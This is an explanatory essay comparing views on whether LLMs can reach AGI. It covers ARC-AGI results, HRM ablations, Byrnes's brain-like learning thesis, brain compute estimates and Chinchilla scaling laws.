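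Symbolic programs can still be very cheap to run. In *Understanding is Compression, Problem-Solving is Search, Intuition is Pattern-Matching*, Case and Danger describe a program with no neural network, built to solve the visual puzzles of ARC-AGI-2, a test that many people thought simple methods could not solve. It scored 13.33% on the public puzzles at a cost of $0.000035 each. When they combined it with the neural system that had won the 2025 contest with 24%, the combined system scored 31.53% on the 2026 contest's leaderboard. The puzzle sets differ, so the size of the gain is uncertain, but the two methods evidently solved some different puzzles.

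### Chollet: learning efficiently and searching for programs

Chollet created the ARC-AGI tests and co-founded ARC Prize to run them. In *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), he argued that skill at a task is a poor measure of intelligence because developers can buy skill with enough training data. He defined intelligence as the efficiency with which a system acquires new skills. Leaving out some weights, his formula for a system that reaches a given level of skill is

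intelligence = average over tasks of [generalisation difficulty ÷ (priors + experience)]

Generalisation difficulty is how far the task differs from what the system has already met, priors are the knowledge it starts with, and experience is the practice it gets. If two players reach the same standard in an unfamiliar game, one after 50 moves and the other after a million practice rounds, the first is more intelligent by this measure.

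In Chollet's account, pretraining gives an LLM a large stock of partial solutions that it can retrieve and blend. A truly new problem requires assembling a new procedure on the spot, so he wants systems to search for a short program that explains the examples they have seen. Trying every program quickly becomes impractical, since 100 basic operations allow 10 billion possible five-step programs and 10²⁰ ten-step ones. He therefore wants a neural network to suggest which programs are worth trying, much as a good chess player considers only a few moves.

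LLMs turned out to be good at making these suggestions. Each puzzle in ARC-AGI-1 shows a few example pairs of coloured grids and asks the solver to work out the rule and apply it to a new grid. In June 2024 Ryan Greenblatt had GPT-4o write about 8,000 Python programs for each puzzle and kept those that reproduced the examples. This scored 50% on a public set of puzzles, when the previous best was about 34%. The best score on the hidden puzzles had risen to only 33% in the four years to early 2024, while LLMs became much larger, so Chollet had good evidence at the time that scaling alone wasn't fixing the problem.

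Scores on the harder tests rose much faster. *ARC Prize 2025* (2026) reports that the winning entry on ARC-AGI-2 in the 2025 contest scored 24% at $0.20 per puzzle. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports that four teams passed 85% in December 2026 and that the winner reached 91.25%. *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) describes a system that scored 87.22% on the contest's public leaderboard. In this system, several copies of an open LLM write and test programs separately, and another step inspects and revises their answers. Frieder attributes the score to many design and training choices working together rather than to any one component.

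ARC-AGI-3 replaced the puzzles with games that come without instructions. ARC Prize tested GPT-6 Astra on these games. The test, introduced in *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), is designed to measure how efficiently a player adapts to something new without using language or outside knowledge. When it launched in March 2026, people could solve every game and the best AI scored 0.26%. In the plain harness, the top score reached 7.78% in July, 62.7% in September and 81.2% in December.

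ARC Prize had expected AI to keep needing many more moves than people, even once it could finish the games. GPT-6 Astra needed about half as many as the typical person. In its notes, it turned each game into a compact code that recorded where the objects were, how they affected each other and which moves to make next. An LLM was doing something close to what Chollet said an intelligent system should do.

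Chollet's formula still leaves him a defence. The test measures how many moves a model makes in a new game, but not how many similar games a company generated to train it, and that practice also belongs in the formula's denominator. A model trained on a million puzzle games would deserve less credit for learning another one quickly. This defence is correct by definition, but it matters less for forecasting, because a company that can generate practice for almost anything may not need an efficient learner. ARC Prize plans to release ARC-AGI-4, with tasks that require inventing new ideas, in early 2027.

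### A brain-inspired network and the source of its score

In June 2025 the Singapore company Sapient published the Hierarchical Reasoning Model (HRM), which seemed to offer an alternative to LLMs. It had 27 million parameters, thousands of times fewer than a leading LLM, and was not pretrained on text. Sapient modelled it on the brain's use of different timescales. A slow module plans and a fast one works out the details, and the two pass information back and forth until they reach an answer. The company reported a score of 41% on ARC-AGI-1 after training on about 1,000 puzzles.

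ARC Prize tested HRM on hidden puzzles. It scored 32% on ARC-AGI-1, impressive for such a small model, and 2% on ARC-AGI-2. The team then changed or removed one part at a time, a method called ablation, to find out which parts produced the score. ARC Prize's *The Hidden Drivers of HRM's Performance on ARC-AGI* gives the results:

| Change | Effect on the ARC-AGI-1 score |
|---|---|
| Replace the slow and fast modules with an ordinary transformer (the standard LLM design) of the same size | Falls by about 5 percentage points at most |
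| Let the model revise its answer once instead of never | Rises by 13 points |
| Allow eight passes over the answer instead of one | Doubles |
| Train only on the 400 puzzles in the test, without 560 others | Falls from 41% to 31% |
| Make 30 altered copies of each puzzle for training instead of 1,000 | Stays within 4% of the best result |

The brain-inspired design contributed very little to HRM's score. Most of the score came from repeatedly revising answers, especially during training, and from practising on the worked examples of the test puzzles. HRM's input also pairs each question with an identification number for the puzzle instead of the worked examples, so it can't attempt a puzzle whose number wasn't in its training data.

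Later work points to the same conclusion. A simpler successor, the Tiny Recursive Model, scored 45% on ARC-AGI-1 and 8% on ARC-AGI-2 with only 7 million parameters. *Tiny Recursive Models on ARC-AGI-1* (2025) found that voting among 1,000 attempts added almost 11 points to the model's score, and that giving the model a blank or random puzzle number reduced its accuracy to zero. In *44% on ARC-AGI-1 in 67 cents*, Vakde matched both models with a small ordinary transformer trained in an hour and a half on one graphics card.

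HRM was only one loose interpretation of brain-like structure, so none of this shows that such structure is useless. But a new architecture's score is weak evidence for the architecture until someone has tested a plain one in its place. Small networks have also kept improving. In the 2026 contest, a model with 76 million parameters, trained from scratch, scored 35.69% on ARC-AGI-2, still far behind systems like Frieder's that start from an LLM.

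### The breakthroughs Sutskever and Hassabis expect

Ilya Sutskever, who helped make scaling work, also thinks something is missing. Sutskever co-founded OpenAI and now runs Safe Superintelligence. He told Dwarkesh Patel in November 2025 that the years from 2020 to 2025 had been an age of scaling and that the field was returning to an age of research. He thinks models generalise much worse than people do. He compared them to a student who practises competitive programming for 10,000 hours and becomes the best at it, but has a less successful career than a talented friend who practises for 100.

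Sutskever was vague about the remedy, saying circumstances made it hard to discuss. He suggested that human emotions work as a value function, a running estimate of how well things are going, and mentioned a man who lost his emotions to brain damage and then took hours to choose his socks. LeCun's trainable critic serves a similar purpose. Sutskever guessed that a system able to learn like a person was 5 to 20 years away. He later clarified that scaling would keep producing improvements, but that something important would still be missing.

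Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, is closer to the scaling view. In December 2025 he said that developers must push scaling as far as it will go, because it will be at least a key component of AGI and might be all of it. But he suspected that AGI would take one or two more breakthroughs as important as the transformer. He has named continual learning and better long-term planning among the things that are missing.

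Sutskever and Hassabis both have some interest in saying this. Sutskever's company has far less computing power than its rivals and needs ideas to matter, and Hassabis runs a laboratory known for its research. Their predictions are also hard to test. Sutskever expected models to keep improving, so the large gains of 2026 aren't evidence against his view. However, Astra's quick learning in unfamiliar games suggests that the gap in generalisation is narrowing in at least one area.

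If language models need another breakthrough, it may not be far off. Alexander uses a rule of thumb called Lindy's law: if something hasn't happened for *s* years, the probability that it won't happen for another *t* years is *s*/(*s* + *t*). The transformer is nine years old, so the chance of waiting more than three years for something equally important is 9/12, or 75%, which leaves a 25% chance of getting it within three years. For an advance as big as deep learning, which he dates to 2010, there is a 25% chance of getting it within about five years. The rule uses no information about AI, so it makes a poor forecast, but it is a fair answer to anyone who assumes that a new idea would take decades.

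### Whether scaffolding already supplies the parts

Defenders of LLMs reply that LLM systems already have all the proposed components. The best agents for ARC-AGI-3 match LeCun's diagram surprisingly well.

| Part | LeCun's design | An LLM agent playing an ARC-AGI-3 game |
|---|---|---|
| Perception | A trained encoder | The LLM, or a program it writes, turns the grid into a list of objects |
| World model | A network that predicts abstract states | A program, written by the LLM, that predicts the next screen |
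| Cost | Fixed preferences and a learned critic | The LLM's guess about the goal of the game |
| Memory | A store of states and costs | Notes, files and a log of past moves |
| Actor | A search for the cheapest sequence of actions | A search through possible moves inside the program |

Zeng, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public*, built an agent of this kind called Schema. The LLM decides which objects matter in a game, writes the rules as a program and checks the program against every move so far. If a prediction fails, it revises the program. It starts planning only when the program passes this check, and it plans by trying out moves in the program instead of in the game. With Schema, GPT-5.6 Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.33% to 95.35%, though its parameters stayed the same. Zeng and colleagues reran the games that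 scored below 80 with more reasoning and kept the better result, which helped somewhat but can't explain an 82-point gain.

Some of what people call scaffolding adds much less than this. Constantin (2026), in *Astra's AGI score came from a harness, not the model*, credits the harness for GPT-6 Astra's near-perfect score. But that harness has no planner or world model, so it restores only memory. Preserving the model's reasoning still makes a large difference for newer models. GPT-6.2 Astra scores 100% with it and 70.3% without it, and Google's Gemini 4 Argon scores 97.5% with it and 49.8% without it.

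Expert sub-networks are a weaker example of modularity. Many LLMs use a "mixture of experts", in which a small router sends each piece of text to a few of many sub-networks. This saves computation because most of the network stays idle at any moment. But nobody assigns one expert to memory and another to planning, so these models don't conflict with LeCun's position. When the French company Mistral examined its Mixtral model in 2024, it found that the experts had no obvious specialisation by subject and seemed to specialise more in features like syntax.

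The agents are a better reply, but their implications differ for each critic. They support Marcus's view. In July 2025 he argued that models which run code to solve problems had accidentally vindicated neurosymbolic AI, and Schema fits his description closely, since a neural network makes the suggestions and an explicit program applies the rules. But if any LLM that can run Python counts as neurosymbolic, the prediction was easy to fulfil. It also gives no reason to expect AGI to be far away, because the symbolic component was already available.

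Chollet was right that solving unfamiliar problems takes something like a search over programs. But this is less of a weakness for LLMs than he thought, because they now write the programs, test them and decide what to try next.

LeCun's view is the hardest to reconcile with these results. He said that agents need a world model, and these agents have one. But he also said that it must come from a different kind of training, and in these games the LLM wrote it. The component also doesn't have to stay outside the model. In July GPT-5.6 Sol needed Schema's elaborate procedure to do well. By December Claude Fable 5.2 scored 81.2% in the plain harness, with nothing outside the model except its own notes, though on a different set of games. Training had apparently taught the model to do much of what the scaffolding used to do.

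LeCun's argument is now strongest for physical tasks, outside such games. An ARC game has fixed rules that a short program can reproduce exactly. Nobody has written a program like that for a wet plate sliding against a dishwasher rack, and the models that mastered the games got almost no dishes into the rack. A world model learned from video might help with such tasks. If robot makers end up connecting one to an LLM, LeCun will have been right that LLMs needed this component, but AGI may still grow out of LLMs, as others expected.

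Steven Byrnes disagrees with both sides. He expects no arrangement of parts around an LLM to be enough for AGI, because he thinks LLMs lack the brain's way of learning.

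## The view that AGI will use a brain-like learning algorithm

Byrnes, a physicist turned AI safety researcher, expects people to build AGI by working out how the brain learns and then writing an algorithm that learns the same way. He calls this brain-like AGI, though it wouldn't be a copy of anyone's brain. Byrnes isn't trying to build it. He thinks it would be very dangerous and hopes researchers don't find the algorithm until someone knows how to make it safe.

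### A learning system and a steering system

In *Two subsystems* (2026), Byrnes divides the brain into two parts. The Learning Subsystem makes up more than 90% of the brain and includes the cortex, the folded outer layer that people use for seeing, speaking and planning. This subsystem starts with no useful knowledge, like a neural network with random parameters, and learns from experience. The Steering Subsystem consists mainly of the hypothalamus and brainstem, small structures deep in the brain that work from birth. They provide reflexes and innate drives, and so determine what counts as reward for the rest of the brain. For example, they make pain feel bad and eating when hungry feel good.

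Byrnes believes that the two parts together run a form of model-based reinforcement learning that nobody has invented yet. Besides strengthening rewarded behaviour, a model-based learner learns to predict the results of its actions and uses those predictions to choose what to do. Suppose a dog always finds its dinner in the kitchen, behind the left-hand door. A dog without a model learns only the habit of going left. If its owner moves the bowl to the garden, behind the right-hand door, it will go left several more times before the habit fades. A dog with a model knows where each door leads, so it goes right as soon as it has seen the bowl in the garden.

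Rats can do something similar with a reward they have never wanted before. In an experiment that Mike Robinson and Kent Berridge published in 2013, a lever appeared just before each rat received a squirt of water as salty as the Dead Sea. The rats learned to turn away from the lever. The researchers then gave them drugs that made them short of salt for the first time. When the lever next appeared, the rats ran up and nibbled it, even though they had not tasted the salty water since getting the drugs. This fits Byrnes's theory well, since the learned part of the brain still predicted salt and only the innate response to salt had changed.

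Byrnes traces every human desire, including compassion and the wish for justice, back to innate rewards. In his *New version of "Intro to Brain-Like-AGI Safety"* (2026), he gives the example of MuZero, a DeepMind program that mastered board games through model-based reinforcement learning. If its reward were always zero, MuZero would make random moves forever and would never start to pursue justice. He also notes that researchers have found small groups of cells in the rodent hypothalamus that control aggression, and others that control parenting. Whoever builds a brain-like AGI will have to choose its rewards, and Byrnes thinks nobody yet knows how to do this safely.

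In *The Sweet Lesson of Neuroscience*, published in Asterisk, the neuroscientist Adam Marblestone calls this account a remarkable synthesis. He had suggested in 2016 that evolution gave the brain many specific training goals, which might each train a different part of the cortex.

Existing model-based programs are impressive but narrow. *Dissolving the deep learning sample efficiency gap* (2026), an essay that disputes some of Byrnes's conclusions, describes two of them. EfficientZero V2 beat the human benchmark on average across 26 Atari games after about two hours of play on each. But in Private Eye, a game with rare rewards, it scored about 100 points, compared with about 70,000 for people. Dreamer 4 learned to find diamonds in Minecraft from 2,500 hours of recorded play, training entirely inside its own predictions of the game. Neither program could learn a language or run a shop, so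 Byrnes expects the brain's model-based algorithm to be substantially different.

### One brain design, from farming to rockets

People already have such an algorithm, which is the strongest evidence that one is possible. Evolution changed the brain relatively little after our ancestors split from those of chimpanzees. People then used basically one brain design to invent farming, science, computers and rockets, none of which had any obvious connection to life on the savannah.

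The instructions for building this brain also have to fit in the genome. Human DNA has about 3 billion base pairs, which at two bits each comes to 750 megabytes, and much of that has nothing to do with the brain. The brain has about 100 trillion synapses, the connections between nerve cells. One bit per synapse would take 12.5 terabytes, about 17,000 times the size of the genome. So the genome is too small to hold a full wiring diagram, but it can hold rules for growing a brain that learns.

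Byrnes concludes that there is a "simple(ish) core of intelligence", and he doesn't think anyone would have to understand the whole brain to discover it. In *Intro to brain-like-AGI safety series just finished* (2022), he likens the necessary knowledge to knowing how to train an image-recognition network, which is much easier than explaining everything that happens inside one.

Byrnes uses running a restaurant as an example of what this core would make possible. He says that people who expect LLMs to become AGI usually imagine a preparatory project, such as collecting thousands of emails from successful restaurant owners or building a simulated restaurant for practice. A human owner opens the restaurant and figures things out without such a project, and Byrnes expects a brain-like AGI to do the same. A commenter under *Foom & Doom 1* replied that the difference hardly matters if AI can do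 the preparation quickly and cheaply. This is a good reply for restaurants but a weaker one for work that has never been done before, because there may be no records to collect and no way to build a simulation.

Byrnes thinks LLMs lack this core and that companies make up for it with enormous computing power and engineering. One of his examples is Nicaraguan Sign Language, which deaf children created, with its own grammar, after schools began bringing them together in the late 1970s without a common sign language. He thinks an LLM trained without any grammatical language wouldn't invent one.

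The example shows that children and LLMs learn differently, but not that a model which already knows hundreds of languages lacks anything it needs to do a job. Byrnes also says in *Foom & Doom 1* that he won't argue there for his belief that LLMs can never reach superintelligence. This leaves a large gap in his case, because the fact that the brain's algorithm works isn't evidence about how far LLMs can go.

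The brain's existence also doesn't prove that the algorithm is easy to find. Another commenter suggested that it could rely on 20 separate innovations, each hard to discover, and the genome has plenty of room for them. Greenblatt pointed out that a 30-page guide could explain the core of a modern LLM, yet LLMs took researchers many years to develop. Byrnes replied that LLMs could probably do everything an incomplete version of the brain's algorithm could do, and do it better. People would therefore notice the algorithm only when it was almost finished, which is one reason he expects AGI to arrive suddenly.

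### The Riemann hypothesis as a comparison

Byrnes argued in 2025 that a much better algorithm could exist even though it would be worth a fortune and nobody has found it, because some valuable ideas take a long time. People could have put wheels on suitcases decades earlier than they did. His main example was the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture from 1859 about the distribution of prime numbers, which nobody had proved even though a proof would bring a million-dollar prize and lasting fame.

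In November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, proved it with Claude. VentureBeat's *AI is collapsing centuries of math and science research into days* (2026) reports that a computer has verified the proof.

This supports Byrnes's point. The proof was possible all along, but many of the world's best mathematicians missed it for 167 years. So the failure to find a better learning algorithm in a few decades is only weak evidence that there isn't one.

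But the proof also counts against Byrnes's claim in the same essay that imitating human text naturally limits LLMs to existing human knowledge. He expected them to remain helpful research tools, comparable to a good software library. No human knew how to prove the Riemann hypothesis, so an LLM has gone beyond that limit in at least one field. Byrnes could fairly reply that mathematics is a special case because its answers are easy to check. People also still set the agenda and supply the initial strategies, according to VentureBeat.

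Byrnes also said that a proof can be very hard to find and still be elegant in hindsight. The first version of this proof was 17 million lines of computer-checkable code. A 76,000-line version followed five days later, and the mathematician Michael Rubinstein confirmed it with his own computer checks. The shorter version is still not elegant, but it shows that the length of a first solution is a poor guide to how simple a later one could be. The size and expense of today's LLMs may be an equally poor guide to how simple later AI could be.

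The comparison with the Riemann hypothesis fails in two ways, which favour different sides. We know that the brain works, whereas mathematicians can't be certain that the hypothesis is true. However, the hypothesis is a precise statement, so everyone knows what would count as success, while nobody can state the goal "find the core of intelligence" that precisely.

### Is the cortex uniform, and does it start empty?

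Byrnes describes the cortex as roughly 100 million copies of one small circuit, each with about six layers of cells. If he is right, a single learning algorithm handles vision, language, movement and planning, and what each area does depends mostly on what it is connected to.

There is good experimental evidence that one area of the brain can learn to do the work of another. In 2000, Mriganka Sur's laboratory at MIT reported rerouting nerve signals from the eyes of newborn ferrets to the part of the brain that normally processes sound. The hearing area developed cells that responded to lines at particular angles, as cells in the visual area do, and the ferrets could use it to see. The cells were arranged in a less orderly way than in a normal visual area, so the areas aren't completely interchangeable.

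Anatomists also see differences between areas. The layers vary in thickness, for example, and the area that controls movement has hardly any fourth layer. Byrnes accepts that evolution has tuned the design, but he thinks a small team of programmers could find the right settings by trial and error.

The claim that the cortex starts empty is more controversial. Byrnes says that the neuroscientists Randall O'Reilly and Jeff Hawkins would probably agree with most of his view. He says that others, including the psychologists Steven Pinker, Leda Cosmides and John Tooby, would strongly disagree because they think evolution built specialised abilities into the cortex.

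Newborn babies turn towards face-like patterns within hours of birth, which seems to support Pinker's side. But John Morton and Mark Johnson argued in 1991 that older structures beneath the cortex cause this, and that the cortex then learns about faces because the baby sees so many of them. O'Reilly cites this work as evidence that the cortex learns from scratch.

Anthony Zador, a neuroscientist at Cold Spring Harbor Laboratory, emphasises innate structure instead. He says people learn language easily because they are born with circuits that are "primed and ready" for it. His view is compatible with a fairly uniform cortex, since evolution could adjust the starting connections in each area without changing how the area learns.

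Whether the cortex starts empty affects how much computing power AGI would need. If it does, a developer with the right algorithm could train a system on about one lifetime of experience. But if evolution has effectively pretrained the cortex over millions of lifetimes, the developer would also have to reproduce the results of that training, and Byrnes's estimates of the computing power needed would be far too low.

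### Do transformers already do what the cortex does?

Researchers may have already found the core that Byrnes is looking for. A commenter under *Foom & Doom 1* quotes Beren Millidge, who has worked in both neuroscience and machine learning, as saying that AI models have "basically cracked many of the secrets of the cortex". The commenter adds that several rival designs, such as Mamba and RWKV, perform about as well as the transformer but not much better, which suggests that scale matters more than the exact design. He also suspects that people are biased against LLMs because their known workings look like a hack. Nobody knows how the cortex works, he argues, so people can imagine that its secret is simple and beautiful. But the transformer and its rivals all learn from the same text in much the same way, so they could share the same limit.

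Brain recordings seem to offer a more direct test. In 2021 Martin Schrimpf and colleagues compared 43 language models with recordings of people reading or hearing sentences. They fitted a simple formula to predict brain activity from a model's internal activity, then tested it on sentences not used in the fitting. With the best models, the formula accounted for nearly all of the predictable variation in some of the recordings. Models that were better at guessing the next word also tended to match the brain better.

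Ebrahim Feghhi and colleagues re-examined these recordings in 2024 and found that earlier researchers had often split neighbouring sentences from the same passage between the fitting data and the test data. Brain activity changes slowly, so the formula could do well just because two scans were close together in time. A crude measure of this closeness predicted the activity better than the LLMs did.

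Even a perfect match between the internal activity of an LLM and a brain wouldn't show that they learn the same way. Any system that predicts language well needs to keep track of grammar and meaning, so the two could end up with similar activity either way. The philosopher Chandra Sripada, quoted in *AI and Human Self-Understanding* (Neuroskeptic, 2026), suggests that LLMs and people may converge on some of the same principles. Byrnes could accept much of this, because he also thinks the cortex learns a model of the world by prediction. He thinks the important differences are that the brain keeps learning throughout life, plans with its model in pursuit of rewards, and doesn't automatically repeat what it observes.

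One commenter, who has built models of the basal ganglia (structures beneath the cortex that help select actions), agrees with Byrnes that LLMs are missing something but disagrees about what it is. To this commenter, the cortex seems to do roughly what a transformer does, so LLMs would need an equivalent of the areas below the cortex, and AGI would be an LLM with some extra components. This is close to LeCun's list of parts, except that an LLM could supply the world model. The available evidence doesn't rule this out, and if it is right, the route to AGI would depart much less from current methods than Byrnes expects.

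### Computing power for a human lifetime

Byrnes thinks that training a brain-like AGI from scratch would take one-thousandth of the computation that developers were using to train LLMs in 2022.

A common estimate is that the brain performs the equivalent of about 10¹⁵ operations a second, where an operation is one multiplication or addition. There are about 10⁹ seconds in 32 years, so a person's brain has performed about 10²⁴ operations by age 32. Training GPT-4, which OpenAI did mostly in 2022, took about 2 × 10²⁵ operations, or 20 times as many. A thousandth of GPT-4's training compute is about 2 × 10²² operations, one-fiftieth of what the brain performs in those 32 years.

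There is no published figure for the newest models, but Genewein and colleagues estimate that spending grows 2.5-fold a year and computation per dollar 1.5-fold. Together, these rates imply that computation grows 3.75-fold a year, or very roughly 200-fold in the four years since GPT-4's training.

| | Operations | Lifetimes of 10²⁴ |
|---|---|---|
| Byrnes's claim for a brain-like AGI | 2 × 10²² | 0.02 |
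| 32 years of brain activity, on Byrnes's estimate of the brain | 10²³ | 0.1 |
| 32 years of brain activity, on the common estimate | 10²⁴ | 1 |
| GPT-4 | 2 × 10²⁵ | 20 |
| Largest training runs of 2026, extrapolated | 4 × 10²⁷ | 4,000 |

Byrnes's total is so low partly because he thinks the brain does less than the common estimate suggests. *Thoughts on hardware / compute requirements for AGI* (2023) starts from a report by Joe Carlsmith, who estimated that between 10¹³ and 10¹⁵ signals cross the brain's synapses each second and that each corresponds to between 1 and 100 operations, which gives a range of 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ operations a second. Byrnes thinks the brain has about 10¹⁴ synapses, that they mostly carry fewer signals than Carlsmith's upper figure assumes, and that one operation per signal is enough. He puts the upper limit at 10¹⁴ operations a second.

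At that rate, 2 × 10²² operations would take 2 × 10⁸ seconds, about as long as a child spends awake by the age of 12. So his claim is optimistic for an AI that is supposed to match adults, but not absurd if his estimate of the brain is right.

Byrnes has a good argument for the lower end of the range. He expects a program that uses the brain's learning method to need much less computation than a simulation of brain cells. Multiplying two numbers directly on a laptop, for example, is vastly faster than having the laptop simulate every transistor in a pocket calculator that multiplies them. Similarly, one programmer needed a 3-gigahertz computer to imitate a 1990 Super Nintendo perfectly, although the console ran at about 3 megahertz. Rougher imitations ran the same games on 25-megahertz computers. Byrnes suggests that using the brain's learning method might reduce the computation perhaps 100-fold,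 but admits that he gives no justification for the number.

Byrnes's claim that one gaming graphics card would be enough is harder to defend. His example, the RTX 4090, performs about 8 × 10¹³ operations a second, so 2 × 10²² operations would take nearly eight years. A commenter under *Thoughts on hardware / compute requirements for AGI* says the card can reach 10¹⁵, which would cut this to about eight months. But that speed would apply only when multiplying large, full tables of numbers, whereas few of the brain's synapses are active at any moment, and graphics cards are bad at exploiting this. Byrnes expects researchers to use about ten data-centre chips and finish in a couple of weeks. Thousands of groups around the world could still afford this.

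Memory could be a bigger problem. Byrnes first estimated that an adult brain stores at most about 10 gigabytes of information. He raised that limit to 100 gigabytes after a reader reminded him of Kim Peek, who had supposedly memorised at least 9,000 books. The RTX 4090 has 24 gigabytes of memory, less than his new limit, but he stands by his original estimate of a 75% chance that a gaming PC with this card could run a human-level AGI at human speed.

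The lifetime calculation partly supports Byrnes. Developers probably began using more than a human lifetime of computation to train models years ago, and their models still can't do everything an adult can. A lack of raw computation probably isn't the reason, unless the true figure for the brain is near the top of Carlsmith's range. However, no adult knows as much as an LLM, so it isn't surprising that an LLM takes more computation to train.

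The calculation also covers only the computing power needed to run the right algorithm, not to find it. Byrnes thinks that if he is badly wrong, the most likely reason is that researchers will miss an important principle the brain uses and make up for it with a much larger computer.

### A child's words and a model's tokens

A child has heard roughly 100 million words by the age of 12. Developers train leading open models on 15 to 40 trillion tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Even after adjusting for tokens being shorter than words, the models are trained on more than 100,000 times as much language as the child has heard.

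Part of the explanation may be that children learn from more than language. The *Dissolving* essay estimates that by age 12, a child's eyes have sent the brain about 15 times as much information as the largest of these text collections contains. The intelligence of people born blind counts against this explanation, as it did against LeCun's similar comparison. Byrnes pointed out in the comments that even deafblind people are basically as intelligent as anyone else, although they still learn a great deal by touch.

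Adults also bring a lot of earlier learning to any new task. In a 2018 experiment by Rachit Dubey and colleagues, people finished a simple video game in under two minutes. When the researchers disguised the ladders, monsters and other objects so that players couldn't recognise them, players took more than 20 minutes. So it is unfair to compare a teenager who learns to drive in 30 hours with a network that starts from nothing.

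Byrnes agrees, but says that a fair comparison still favours the brain. Nobody can take a general learning algorithm, give it the equivalent of 18 years of videos, books and virtual worlds, and then teach it to drive in 30 hours. If this were possible, he argues, companies would have done it instead of collecting billions of miles of driving data.

The essay also points to the brain's size. The brain has perhaps 15 times as many synapses as one of the largest LLMs is rumoured to have parameters, and larger networks need less data to reach the same performance. But size alone probably can't explain the gap. A widely used scaling law, a formula fitted to the results of many training runs, gives a model's prediction error as

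error = *E* + *A*/*N*^α + *B*/*D*^β

where *N* is the number of parameters, *D* is the number of training tokens, and the other letters are constants. A larger network reduces only the middle term. With the constants that Tamay Besiroglu and colleagues published in 2024, the last term is about 2 for the words a child hears and about 0.02 for 40 trillion tokens. An LLM trained on a child's share of language would therefore predict text badly even if it were infinitely large. The formula may not hold so far from the experiments behind it, but it suggests that brains either get a lot from other sources or learn differently.

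Brains could learn differently from artificial networks without using an unknown algorithm. In *Human-like Neural Nets by Catapulting*, the essayist Gwern proposes that brains generalise well because they are very large for the amount of data they receive and adjust a lot in response to each experience. He suggests training artificial networks the same way, on small, varied and carefully filtered datasets. If this works, developers could close much of the gap between artificial networks and brains without learning anything new about the cortex.

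It also isn't clear that an AGI that learned from less data would need little computation. EfficientZero and Dreamer need little real experience because they do a lot of extra computation on each piece of it, replaying old events and simulating new ones. The essay concludes that most ways of saving data require more computation, and that training an AGI would probably take at least 1,000 times as much as the best consumer card can provide. Byrnes replied that data efficiency was never his main reason for expecting AGI to need little computation, and that his estimate comes mostly from how much computation he thinks the brain does. That figure is disputed, so the comparison between words and tokens does little to support his estimate.

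Driving could eventually provide a test. The essay gives a 60% chance that a much larger version of EfficientZero V2, perhaps with a few standard additions, could learn to drive as well as a person from about two years of varied driving experience. It would need over 1,000 times as much memory as the computer in a current Tesla. If it succeeded, the brain's way of learning would look much less mysterious, but it would also seem to require a lot of computing hardware.

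## How much capability more compute still buys

LLM developers are betting on more computation. Whether they are right depends on how much ability the next tenfold increase will add, which differs for pretraining, reinforcement learning and inference compute. Researchers know the return on pretraining most precisely, but that return is a poor guide to what a model can do.

### The 2022 scaling law for pretraining

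Hoffmann and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, trained over 400 models at DeepMind, the largest with 16 billion parameters, on between 5 and 500 billion tokens. They fitted the results with the formula that came up earlier in the comparison between children and LLMs:

*L*(*N*, *D*) = *E* + *A*/*N*^α + *B*/*D*^β

*L* is the loss, the model's average error in predicting the next token. For each token, the error is the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to the token that came next. *N* and *D* are again the numbers of parameters and training tokens. *E* is the error that would remain with an infinitely large model and unlimited data, because text is partly unpredictable, like the surname that follows "Dear Ms". *A* and α describe how the error caused by the network's limited size shrinks as the network grows, and *B* and β do the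 same for the error caused by limited data. The fitted values were *E* = 1.69, *A* = 406.4, *B* = 410.7, α = 0.34 and β = 0.28.

Training a network with *N* parameters on *D* tokens of text takes roughly 6*ND* operations, so a developer with a fixed compute budget *C* has to choose between a larger network and more text. Error is lowest when *N* grows in proportion to *C*^(β/(α+β)) and *D* in proportion to *C*^(α/(α+β)). Both exponents are close to a half, so a developer with ten times the compute should make the network about three times larger and train it on about three times as much text.

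The last two terms add up to the reducible error, the part that scaling can remove. With the best split, this error is proportional to *C*^(−αβ/(α+β)), or about *C*^−0.15. Since 10^−0.15 is about 0.7, ten times the compute removes about 30% of the reducible error.

*Chinchilla Scaling* (Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024) found that these constants fitted the original experiments badly, because the fitting program had stopped too early and rounding the constants made the fit worse. Its own fit gives *E* = 1.82, *A* = 482, *B* = 2,085, α = 0.35 and β = 0.37. With those values, ten times the compute removes about 34% of the reducible error. The table starts from Chinchilla, the model Hoffmann and colleagues built to test their advice, and scales its size and training data equally.

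| Compute | Parameters | Tokens | Reducible error, 2022 constants | Reducible error, 2024 refit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chinchilla | 70 billion | 1.4 trillion | 0.247 | 0.157 |
| 10 times as much | 220 billion | 4.4 trillion | 0.175 | 0.104 |
| 100 times | 700 billion | 14 trillion | 0.124 | 0.069 |
| 1,000 times | 2.2 trillion | 44 trillion | 0.088 | 0.046 |

Each tenfold increase in compute removes about the same proportion of the remaining reducible error, but a smaller amount. Halving the reducible error takes about 90 times the compute with the original constants and about 50 times with the refitted ones.

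Under a scaling law published in 2020, a developer with ten times the compute should make the network about five times larger and use less than twice the data. DeepMind's Gopher, with 280 billion parameters, dates from that period. Chinchilla was trained with the same compute as Gopher but had a quarter of the parameters and over four times the data, and it performed clearly better. The Chinchilla rule, that network size and data should grow in equal proportion, has held up. *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (2025) confirmed that it holds even if the parameter counts used to derive it contain sizeable errors. But developers now often train a network on far more text than the rule implies, because a smaller network is cheaper to run for millions of users. They also use much of their training compute for reinforcement learning, which the rule doesn't cover.

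### Why lower error is hard to convert into ability

With the 2022 constants, Chinchilla's total loss is 1.94, so the geometric mean of the probabilities it gives the correct next token is about 14%. Ten times the compute would raise that to 15.5%, and infinite compute to 18.5%. From these numbers alone, one would conclude that pretraining had almost nothing left to offer in 2022.

Test scores can rise substantially even when loss falls only slightly. Gopher's loss was 1.99 by the same formula, so Chinchilla's was less than 3% lower. On MMLU, a set of exam questions in 57 subjects, Chinchilla scored 67.6% to Gopher's 60.0%. Expert forecasters had expected the best score to reach only 63.4% by June 2023, more than a year after Chinchilla's result. On a test of whether models avoid repeating common misconceptions, Chinchilla scored 43.6% to Gopher's 29.5%.

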